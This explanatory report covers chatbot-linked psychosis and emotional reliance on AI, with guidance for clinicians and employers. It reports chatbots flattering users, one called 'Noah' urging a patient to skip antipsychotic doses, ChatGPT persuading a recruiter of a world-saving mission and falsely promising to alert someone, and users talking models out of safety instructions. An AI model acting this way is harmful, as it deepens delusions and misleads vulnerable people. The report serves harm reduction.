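Asking patients about their AI use takes little effort and carries little risk, so services needn't wait for a trial. Taking a chatbot away from someone who depends on it could do harm, so the lack of evidence matters more for that decision. Kahlon and colleagues propose a trial that would randomly assign patients to either the usual intake interview or one with structured questions and brief advice about AI.

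### Official guidance and personal proposals

The main official guidance in the United States is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The association wants clinicians to raise the subject of chatbot use themselves, help patients set boundaries and watch vulnerable patients more closely. It accepts chatbots as a supplement to continuing therapy but not as a replacement. In September 2026, its magazine published *Understanding "AI psychosis"*, about psychologists' efforts to win safeguards for vulnerable users.

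In October 2025, the American Psychiatric Association published a special report by Adrian Preda, the editor of its news magazine. Its warning signs and treatment plan are one psychiatrist's ideas, not the association's policy. In *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, an AI-voiced podcast that he checked against his report, Preda stresses that researchers still need to test them. In August 2026, Kahlon and colleagues were still calling on the association to issue guidance for everyday practice.

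In Britain, Paul Bradley, an adviser to the Royal College of Psychiatrists, told reporters for *'Sliding into an abyss'* that chatbots are no substitute for professional care. Kumari (2026), in an editorial in one of the college's journals, called for research on "chatbot psychosis" and for policies to reduce harm. The charity Rethink Mental Illness, in *Digital mental health support*, tells patients that AI tools can be a helpful first step but don't replace people. None of the three gives clinicians a set of questions to ask.

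### Asking without shame

Many patients won't mention a chatbot unless someone asks. In McBain and colleagues' survey, nearly two-thirds of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Shaddy Saba of New York University, who wrote a paper on the subject with William Weeks, describes one way to ask in Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026). Saba suggests mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking, "Is that the case for you? Have you tried that?"

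The clinician then asks first what helped, and then what didn't. A patient who expects a lecture has good reason to deny using a chatbot. The conversation may also bring out things the patient hasn't told anyone else. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that people often tell chatbots what they fear others would judge them for, which can include suicidal thoughts.

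However, friendly curiosity isn't enough. *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use* describes a test in which Torous's team gave more than 100 clinicians a short case. In the case, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety has left a support group that was helping him, and now talks to a chatbot for several hours a night because it "understands me better than anyone". Most clinicians responded with curiosity, but many didn't ask basic questions about how much he used the chatbot and when.

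The table adapts questions from Torous, Preda and the screening questionnaire that Karthik Sarma's group is developing at UCSF.

| What the clinician needs to know | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Amount and timing | How long do you usually talk to it, and how late at night? |
| Purpose | What do you get from it, and how do you feel afterwards? |
| Replacement | What have you given up, or whom do you see less, since you started? |
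| Secrecy | Are you honest with other people about how much you use it? |
| Trust | If it disagreed with your doctor, which would you believe? |
| Beliefs about the chatbot | Does it feel like talking to a program, a person or something else? |
| Danger | Has it ever encouraged something that could hurt you or someone else? |

Clinicians need to ask more than once, because someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes may be confiding in it a few months later. Kahlon and colleagues also want clinicians to record the answers where others can search for them. Future studies of patient records would then miss fewer cases than the Danish one did. Early psychosis clinics have the strongest reason to ask. Psychiatric News reported that cases at Vanderbilt were rare overall but most common in people having a first episode.

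### Judging the answers

No validated questionnaire yet scores these answers, so clinicians have to judge what role the chatbot plays in a person's life. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* recommends starting with the need the patient is trying to meet. Two people could each spend half an hour a day with a chatbot for very different reasons. A socially anxious man might rehearse introductions and then use them at a party, which the American Psychological Association considers a reasonable use. A woman might complain about her marriage every night so that she never has to raise the problem with her husband.

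The risks also depend on the patient's condition. Torous warns that reassurance from a chatbot can strengthen the cycle of OCD, that a chatbot may fail to challenge the distorted beliefs of someone with an eating disorder, and that people with depression may use one to go over the same painful thoughts.

The association lists three signs of over-reliance: preferring the chatbot to people, hiding its use and spending too much time on it. Secrecy is weaker evidence than it sounds, at least among young users, if nearly two-thirds of them tell nobody. Lying about the hours or deleting conversations before a parent sees them is stronger evidence.

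Sarma's questionnaire, as described in UCSF Magazine, combines familiar signs of problem gambling and gaming, such as failed attempts to stop, with three possible new ones: being unable to finish tasks without a chatbot, preferring it to family and friends, and misunderstanding what it is, for example by believing that it has feelings. Sarma doesn't think any one of the new signs is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be. That seems right, since many healthy people would admit to one of them.

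Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest also checking whether heavy use coincides with sleeplessness, intoxication or acute stress. If a patient talks to a chatbot for six hours only on nights when he can't sleep, treating the insomnia may do more good than restricting his chatbot use.

### Reading the conversations together

If the patient agrees, a clinician can read some of the conversations with them. Kahlon and colleagues advise looking at what the patient typed as well as what the chatbot replied. The prompts "Do I have bipolar disorder?" and "List the reasons I definitely have bipolar disorder" will probably get different answers, and a patient may remember only that ChatGPT "confirmed" the diagnosis.

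A transcript can still mislead someone who reads it without the patient. Kahlon and colleagues describe a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia, stable on medication, who asked ChatGPT for ordinary advice about safety at home and got standard replies. He gradually came to read them as warnings meant for him, stopped his antipsychotic and relapsed. A stranger would have seen nothing wrong with the replies, so the clinician also needs to ask what the patient thought they meant.

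Consent to read a patient's AI conversations matters for practical as well as ethical reasons. The conversations may contain things the patient has never told anyone, and a patient who feels searched may delete later ones. Having the clinician and patient choose a few excerpts together is less intrusive than having the patient hand over a phone, though it lets the patient leave out the worst parts. Clinicians can also explain that companies store these conversations and may use them to train their models.

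### The 19-year-old and Noah

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old who had been prescribed an antipsychotic. A peer-support worker gained his trust and confirmed that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". When he raised concerns about his medication, Noah repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. Without knowing this, his doctors could easily have concluded that the antipsychotic didn't work for him.

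With his and his parents' agreement, the team switched him to a long-acting injection, which he soon needed only once a month. The team asked about the relationship rather than arguing with him about whether Noah was right, and told him plainly that Noah's advice to stop the medication had put his health at risk. In four weekly sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with their users and aren't clinicians.

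He and the team also wrote a safety plan. He would delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short, supervised tasks. For support, he would rely mainly on an in-person group for people with social anxiety.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call this approach digital harm reduction. In public health, harm reduction means making a risky behaviour less dangerous without insisting that the person stop completely. Here it meant accepting that the bond felt real to the patient, teaching him how the software worked and gradually shifting his reliance towards people. Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions, went to more social groups and used the chatbot less. He also began to say he was disappointed in Noah for misleading him.

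We can't tell from this case which part of the plan helped. The injection could explain most of the improvement, since his stability closely followed how reliably he took it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that they relied on general evidence about helping patients keep to their treatment, because none exists specifically for patients whom a chatbot has discouraged from it. The firmest lesson is that if a patient secretly skips half of his tablets, his doctor may misdiagnose the problem and raise the dose or change the drug unnecessarily.

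Deleting the chat history removes material that could feed the delusion, but it also removes the best record of how the delusion grew. For someone who is attached to the chatbot, the deletion may feel like a death. Before deleting anything, a team could offer to read the important parts with the patient and keep a copy where he won't come across it every day.

### Involving family

Relatives often notice a change before a clinician does, as the 19-year-old's parents did. Olisaeloka and colleagues want safety plans to include families and teach them early warning signs such as withdrawal and changes in mood. The American Psychological Association also advises parents to watch for changes in sleep and talk of an "AI friend". Tong and colleagues propose working with the family alongside standard treatment for psychosis, partly because loneliness can drive people to the chatbot.

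An adult patient may not want relatives involved, particularly if a delusion is about them. A clinician can usually still listen to a worried sister without telling her anything the patient has said. She may know things he is unlikely to mention, such as that he has stopped going to work or that his light is on all night.

Relatives also need an alternative to arguing. The team's approach with the 19-year-old suggests talking about a specific harm, such as lost sleep or missed medication, before trying to disprove the belief.

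### When to act urgently

Preda describes warning signs in thought, mood, behaviour and sleep. The table's right-hand column adds invented examples of behaviour that usually wouldn't be alarming by itself.

| Area | Warning signs | Usually not alarming alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Paranoia; personal messages in random events; a belief that the chatbot is a trapped soul or higher power | Giving the chatbot a name |
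| Mood | Euphoria, rage or sudden swings into despair | Feeling cheered up after a conversation |
| Behaviour | Pacing, impulsive acts, constant preoccupation with the chatbot | Chatting on the bus every day |
| Sleep | Very little sleep for several nights running | One late night |

Pierre and colleagues also name immersion in chatbot use and deification (treating the chatbot as a godlike authority) as red flags. Most of the other signs are ordinary symptoms of mania or psychosis, which makes the list more useful because a clinician can treat the illness without first deciding whether the chatbot caused it.

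If patients can't look after themselves, or pose an immediate danger to themselves or others, Preda considers hospital the only safe option. Patients with mania or loss of reality testing should be assessed urgently even when nobody has mentioned harm. Someone as sleepless and grandiose as the London man who thought he had completed life may give away their savings or stop eating before the next routine appointment.

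Gavin's *AI and psychosis* reports similar advice from Stephan Taylor, chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan. He says anyone who senses that a person no longer shares their reality should help that person get professional care. Research on psychosis in general shows that people respond better to treatment the sooner they reach a specialist service. In the United States, people in crisis and those worried about them can call or text 988 at any hour.

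### Stop at once or cut down?

Preda recommends that patients whose psychosis seems to involve a chatbot stop using it immediately. He believes the chatbot keeps the delusion going, and reports that patients in published cases regained contact with reality relatively quickly once they stopped. Taylor compares such cases to folie à deux, in which the person who has taken on someone else's delusion often recovers only after the two separate.

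The case reports only weakly support this. Patients who lose access to a chatbot in hospital usually also get medication, regular sleep and distance from drugs, any of which could explain a quick recovery. The Danish student recovered even though he kept talking to ChatGPT in hospital. He might have recovered faster without it, but his case suggests that stopping immediately isn't always necessary.

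Suddenly removing the chatbot could also harm a patient who is emotionally dependent on it. People whose companions changed overnight described something like a breakup, and a patient in crisis would struggle to cope with one. In interviews that Kahlon and colleagues cite, some people felt rejected at their lowest point when a chatbot interrupted the conversation with a safety message, and one person began to censor what they told it. A patient might likewise respond to a clinician's ban by hiding their chatbot use. An adult living at home can download another chatbot in a minute, so a limit the patient has agreed to is likely to last longer than a ban.

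Shah and Morrin take a middle position. They suggest discussing a "digital safety care plan" with patients, which would restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis when clinically needed. Olisaeloka and colleagues prefer structured limits, combined with better sleep, less drug use and more human support.

The best choice probably depends on what the chatbot is doing. If it is reinforcing a delusion, keeping a manic patient awake or advising against medication, each conversation may add to the danger. There is then a strong case for stopping at once, provided someone stays in touch with the patient and takes the loss seriously.

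Services can move more slowly when a patient is dependent but still in touch with reality. Suppose a woman talks to a companion for three hours every night and has stopped seeing her friends. She and her therapist might first agree that she will put the phone away at eleven, to protect her sleep. Next she could arrange to see a friend every Wednesday, and only then start to shorten the conversations on other nights. By then she would have someone else to talk to after a bad day. In its guide for patients, the American Psychological Association similarly advises capping use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026).

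No trial has compared stopping abruptly with cutting down gradually. With either approach, the clinician should check soon afterwards how the patient is sleeping, whether suicidal thoughts have appeared and whether the patient is really using the AI less.

### Plans written while well

Someone who has recovered from psychosis often knows how it began. Many services already help such patients write a plan for spotting and handling a relapse. *Delusions by design?*, a 2025 paper by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, proposes extending these plans to chatbots through "digital advance statements". Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, explains what one could contain:

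- themes that have appeared in the person's past delusions
- early warning signs in their thinking, mood and behaviour
- permission for the chatbot to step in gently if these return
- a calming message that the person has written to their future self.

The patient, ideally with a clinician, would put this into the chatbot's standing instructions. An invented example might read:

> "If I write that strangers are sending me signals, or that I've been awake for two nights, don't help me look for a pattern. Tell me this has happened before, show me my note and ask me to ring my sister."

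The idea respects the patient's own wishes and addresses a weakness of chatbots, which often lack a user's history. A chatbot might treat a remark about signals on the radio as the start of a story unless the plan identified such remarks as a warning sign.

But a plan of this kind could fail just when the patient needs it. Kirk and colleagues' simulation showed that users can get a model to stop following an instruction, and even good models can become less reliable in very long conversations. A patient who has come to believe in the signals can also delete the instructions or open a different app. The plan could also be triggered by mistake, for instance if the patient asks for help with a spy novel. And the patient has to give a company a description of their worst symptoms.

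The plan should therefore include at least one person. The patient could show the same list of warning signs to his sister, agree in advance that she may ring the clinic, and write down the number. She can't read every conversation, but a chatbot may stop following the plan after 300 messages, and its promise to alert someone may be false, as Allan Brooks discovered. According to Sim, a later version of Morrin's paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* calls for patients and clinicians to design such protocols together. Nobody has yet reported whether they prevent relapses.

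### When a service runs the chatbot

Some services themselves offer patients chatbots, and the evidence on this is better. Kahlon and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 randomised trials of chatbots that guide people through cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to test unhelpful thoughts. On average, the chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.55 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.26. The benefits were smaller at follow-up, and the certainty of the evidence was rated low or very low. These programs follow a set structure, so we can't tell from the results whether open-ended conversations with ChatGPT would help.

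A clinical chatbot also needs a way to hand a patient over to staff. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a prototype for adults awaiting treatment for an eating disorder. Psychologists and people who had experienced an eating disorder helped design it. The chatbot couldn't alert a service if it detected risk, so it told users beforehand that it was neither a person nor a crisis service. When it detected risk, it gave them crisis contacts or ended the session.

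This is honest, but it leaves the next step to someone who may be too unwell to take it. Ending the session could also feel like another rejection to a person who has already waited months for care. The psychiatrist Matcheri Keshavan and colleagues go further in a commentary that Abesadze and colleagues summarise. They support generative AI for people with serious mental illness only as an addition to care, with clinician supervision and a set route for escalation.

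A clinic is in a better position than an AI company to provide one, because it has far fewer users and already knows who they are. Suppose 500 people on a waiting list use its chatbot, and software flags 4% of them in a given week. If a nurse spends 15 minutes on each alert, the work takes:

500 × 0.04 × 15 ÷ 60 = 5 hours a week

One nurse could read every alert, check the patient's record and phone the patient. The nurse would need to see the messages that caused the alert, or the patient would have to explain everything again. The clinic would also have to decide who reads an alert that arrives at midnight. If nobody will read it until nine the next morning, the clinic needs to tell patients that before they start typing.

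## What can employers do without spying on staff?

Employers can lower the risks of emotional reliance on AI without reading anyone's conversations. They can teach staff how chatbots flatter people, choose assistants that don't pose as friends, make it easy to ask a colleague for help, and respond when someone's behaviour changes. Little of this advice rests on research in real workplaces, and much of it comes from law firms, consultancies and companies that sell counselling.

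### How many people confide in AI at work?

The best figures come from a survey of 1,545 American office and professional workers by Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI is my best friend in my work* (2026) reports that 74% used AI for at least one kind of personal or social support, including the 64% who sought career advice. Half used AI for friendship and enjoyment, and 35% for emotional support or coping with stress.

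Everyone in the survey already used AI regularly, so the 35% doesn't apply to the whole workforce. According to a Gallup figure cited by Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, 30% of American employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a week. If 35% of those employees turn to it for emotional support, the share of all employees is:

0.30 × 0.35 ≈ 0.105

That is about one in ten, a rough estimate that includes anyone who takes comfort from AI, whether or not they depend on it.

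Only 12% of Hadley and Wright's respondents said AI made them feel less lonely, and 52% were moderately or highly lonely. Hadley told Canadian HR Reporter that talking to AI doesn't solve loneliness, though the data don't suggest it makes people lonelier in general.

Catherine Connelly, who studies organisational behaviour at McMaster University, doubts that many employees form bonds with chatbots. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Are employees building emotional connections with ChatGPT?*, she calls such talk "marketing hyperbole" and says adult professionals know that chatbots are tools. She is probably right about most of them, but someone who knows a chatbot is a tool could still become attached to it.

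In *Artificial Empathy*, Ahmad and Phillips (2026) compare AI with the psychologist Carl Rogers's conditions for successful therapy. They argue that AI can offer acceptance without judgement and simulated empathy, but not congruence, a match between what a therapist expresses and what they feel. This helps explain why staff might confide in a chatbot, but the work includes no survey of staff, so it can't show how many do or whether it harms them.

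There is more evidence that AI replaces small exchanges between colleagues. BetterUp Labs, part of a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 American desk workers. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 20% habitually went to AI rather than colleagues, and 49% said teammates came to them less often because they asked AI first.

In an experiment, Chow and colleagues asked 248 office and professional workers to imagine doing a task with or without AI, then to rate how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. Imagining AI use lowered the rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was not statistically significant for looking up information or for seeking a colleague's reassurance about a piece of work. These are small changes in what people said they would do, and the researchers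 did not observe how they behaved at work.

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that AI can also increase interaction between coworkers. Chow and colleagues cite research in which frequent AI users were lonelier and slept worse, but also felt a greater need for company and helped their coworkers more.

### What is different about work?

An adult can delete a companion app but may not be free to refuse a tool their employer expects them to use. Allan Brooks is a corporate recruiter whom ChatGPT convinced that the fate of the world depended on him. In HRD's *AI psychosis prompts calls for workplace accommodations*, he says many employers press staff to use AI as much as they can, without explaining how chatbots work or how they might affect mental health.

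An employer may also be able to read what staff type, depending on the product, its settings and the law. UCSB Technology Management, the department where Ahmad and Phillips work, warns that when employees confide in AI, their troubles become digital records that their superiors could access and use. An employee who asks the company's assistant to soften an angry email may add that she is having panic attacks, without thinking of this as telling her employer.

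Employers must keep staff safe, respect their privacy and avoid discriminating against them, and these duties can conflict. Scanning conversations for signs of distress might help someone in danger, but the company would also learn who is depressed, pregnant or looking for another job. If it later dismissed one of those people, it would struggle to show that the information had not influenced the decision.

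The law limits what employers can ask about an employee's health. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally allows medical questions to current employees only if they are job-related and necessary for the business. The employer must keep the answers confidential and separate from personnel files. European data protection law gives health information extra protection.

Disability law may give some employees a right to work without AI. Under Ontario's Human Rights Code, employers must accommodate people with disabilities when a workplace rule could affect them badly. Randy Ai, a Toronto lawyer who represents Brooks in an employment matter, argues that AI psychosis should count as a disability, so that Brooks could ask to do his job without AI. Ai told HRD that the law doesn't yet recognise this and that he knew of no lawsuit based on the argument. An employee with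 a diagnosed psychotic disorder would have a much simpler case, because the code already covers mental health conditions.

Monitoring can itself harm mental health. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026) examines AI for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Its list of risks, as quoted in HRD's *AI adoption raises psychosocial risks at work, ILO warns*, includes intrusive surveillance and excessive data collection. An employer that scanned conversations to protect its staff would add to those risks.

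Scanning could also fail because staff would switch to personal accounts, where the employer doesn't control privacy settings or safeguards. UC Today's *Employees Are Forming Relationships With AI Agents at Work* cites a KPMG study in which 57% of employees hid their use of AI and 48% had put sensitive company information into public tools. Knowing that the company reads their conversations would give staff another reason to hide their use.

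### Training, personas and privacy

Training is the most common proposal. Brooks wants employers to teach staff about chatbots' manipulative traits and invented facts. Fisher Phillips, an American law firm, recommended in 2024 that employers regularly explain AI's limits. A trainer could show how agreeable an assistant is by asking it why a plan is excellent and then, in a new conversation, why the same plan is bad.

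Teaching staff about sycophancy is cheap and worth doing. In Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner's model, knowing about it gave simulated users some protection. But training may not protect someone who hasn't slept for two nights, and the woman who looked for her dead brother with ChatGPT's help already understood language models well.

Employers can also limit how human their assistant seems. *When AI gets Personal* (Van Zelderen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how employees respond emotionally to human-like AI agents in a virtual workspace. According to a summary of the paper, employers should match an agent's appearance and abilities to realistic expectations. For example, a company could remove the assistant's name, its face and any claims to have feelings.

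Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots provides stronger evidence for this. The appeal of warmth faded over the month, which also suggests that a company shouldn't choose an assistant after a short pilot. However, a plain persona won't stop people from confiding in an assistant.

A company that changes its assistant should tell staff beforehand. APCO, a consultancy, warns that employees may resist an update if it makes the assistant seem less personable. Most will find the change a nuisance, but a few may feel they have lost a confidant.

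Ahmad and Phillips want stronger privacy laws for people who confide in AI at work. Employers can adopt clear rules without waiting for those laws. An employer could tell staff who can open their conversations, for what reasons, who must approve it and when the company deletes them. It should explain this before people start typing, in a few sentences rather than a long policy. Legal-Island's *The Rise of the Artificial Colleague* says that HR and IT need to discuss sensitive disclosures together, which makes sense because HR usually writes the rules and IT controls the settings. Few companies seem to have done this. In a Workday survey cited by UC Today, 22% of employees said their company had shared any guidelines on responsible AI use.

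Employers should also involve staff in these decisions. Eurofound reports that a 2024 survey by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, found a lack of consultation when European workplaces introduced AI. In EU-OSHA's case studies of technology that automates mental work, companies used training, clear communication and social support to reduce mental overload. The same measures could plausibly help with emotional reliance, though the case studies didn't test that.

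### Making it easier to ask a person

Connelly thinks that when an employee takes problems to ChatGPT instead of to a manager or colleague, it is a sign of a wider problem in the workplace. She recommends mentoring, approachable managers, and telling new staff that asking questions is a normal part of the job. A new employee who asks a senior colleague a question over coffee learns the answer and the context behind it, and also gets to know the colleague.

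Hadley suggests configuring assistants to sometimes send people to a colleague instead of answering, and using the time AI saves for shared meals or team outings. She and Wright also want coaching, mentoring and conflict resolution to remain mainly human work. Chow and colleagues' results suggest adding brainstorming, the task in which AI most reduced people's wish to ask for help.

Their experiment also found that people were more willing to ask a colleague for help when they imagined using AI in a workspace that colleagues could see. The difference was about 0.3 points, larger than the average drop caused by using AI at all. One participant liked not having to explain a problem from scratch. But people may not want their whole team to read personal messages, such as one about a divorce. A company could offer a shared space for each project and a separate private one, and let staff choose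 which to use.

Many employers also pay for an employee assistance programme (EAP), which gives staff confidential, usually short-term counselling. ComPsych, which sells such programmes, offers employers a guide to healthy AI use with ready-made messages for staff. Make Difference Media's *The quiet rise of ChatGPT as an EAP substitute* advises employers not to ban general chatbots but to provide "clinically governed" ones. Wysa's chief marketing officer wrote the article, and Wysa sells such a chatbot. The advice may still be sound, but a company should ask for trial results before buying anything.

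Counselling only helps people who use it. Legal-Island points out that a chatbot can help someone work out what they need before they approach HR. An assistant could therefore show the EAP's number when a user mentions stress, without reporting this to the employer.

### What should managers look out for?

Fisher Phillips wants managers to watch for signs of unhealthy attachment and step in early. The firm's examples include giving an AI a name, calling it a friend, seeking comfort from it and defending it against criticism. But 28% of the people in Hadley and Wright's survey described AI in human terms, such as "teammate" or "friend". In a company with 1,000 similar employees, a manager who acted on that sign alone would have to speak to 280 people, most of whom are probably fine.

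UNLEASH's *AI psychosis* (2026) says managers should tell HR when an employee has an intense, human-like relationship with an AI tool or expresses delusional or paranoid ideas. The first of these needs care, because an intense relationship that harms neither the employee nor their work is arguably none of the employer's business. A manager has better reason to speak up about changes anyone could see, such as missed deadlines, exhaustion or withdrawal from colleagues, and can do so without mentioning AI.

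In the same article, Jason Walker of Adler University objects to stricter policing. "You cannot police your way to good judgement," he says, and he doesn't want HR staff to become "workplace cops". He would rather companies named, in writing, a person responsible for each significant decision. He is mainly concerned about staff who let AI think for them, rather than staff who confide in it. But his remedy could also help with false beliefs, because someone who must explain a decision to a colleague has to test the idea on a person.

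Walker's remedy does little for an employee who is lonely or already unwell. Serena Huang, a former HR leader who advises companies on AI, recommends using short surveys and focus groups to learn how staff in general are coping, including whether they feel anxious about AI or connected to other people. A usage dashboard would show that someone had sent 300 messages in a week, but not whether they were frightened or finishing a report. The surveys should be anonymous, and the company shouldn't publish separate results for a team as small as four.

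### An illustration: the hidden messages

In this invented example, Daniel pays suppliers for an engineering firm. He insists to his manager, Ruth, that the company's AI assistant has revealed that the directors keep a second set of accounts and that the payment references contain messages meant for him.

Daniel's claim about the accounts could be true, so Ruth should pass it to whoever handles reports of wrongdoing. That person should check invoices and ledgers, not Daniel's conversations. If Ruth dismissed everything he said because some of it sounded strange, the firm could miss a fraud and punish a whistleblower.

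Ruth doesn't need to decide whether Daniel is ill or win an argument about the messages. She might say:

> "I don't see messages in the references, but I can see how much this is worrying you. If you think the accounts are wrong, I'll help you report it today, and someone outside our team will check. How are you doing? Is there anyone you'd like to call?"

She tells HR the same day. She doesn't ask whether he has a diagnosis or takes medication, ask to see his phone, request his conversations from IT or tell colleagues that he has "AI psychosis". What happens next depends on how he seems.

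| What Ruth sees or hears | What she does | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel is worried but accepts that he may be mistaken | Gives him the EAP's number and arranges to talk again in two days | The date, his concern and what she offered |
| His work is suffering, or he asks to stop using the assistant | Asks HR to refer him to occupational health, and tells him why | Specific changes, such as two missed payment runs |
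| He can't consider that he may be wrong, or has barely slept for several nights | Helps him get medical care that day and asks HR to call occupational health at once | His words, what she saw and whom she called |
| He talks about suicide, threatens someone or can't keep himself safe | Calls emergency services and, if it is safe, stays with him | The time, his words and whom she called |

Occupational health staff are doctors and nurses who advise employers on how health affects work. HR should ask them whether Daniel can do his job safely and what would help, not what illness he has. They might suggest that he work without the assistant for a while. Ruth should tell him that this is temporary and that he can discuss it, because a sudden ban could feel like a punishment or seem to prove that the firm has something to hide.

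Ruth's notes should describe what happened without guessing at a diagnosis. She can record that Daniel said the payment references contain messages for him, but calling him delusional would be a medical opinion. HR keeps any medical advice in a separate confidential file, and the investigator keeps the allegation about the accounts in another.

The firm also supplied the assistant, so it should find out whether the assistant encourages other employees in the same way. Ruth can report the problem to the team that runs the assistant without naming Daniel. The team can then test it with similar claims, without opening any of his conversations.
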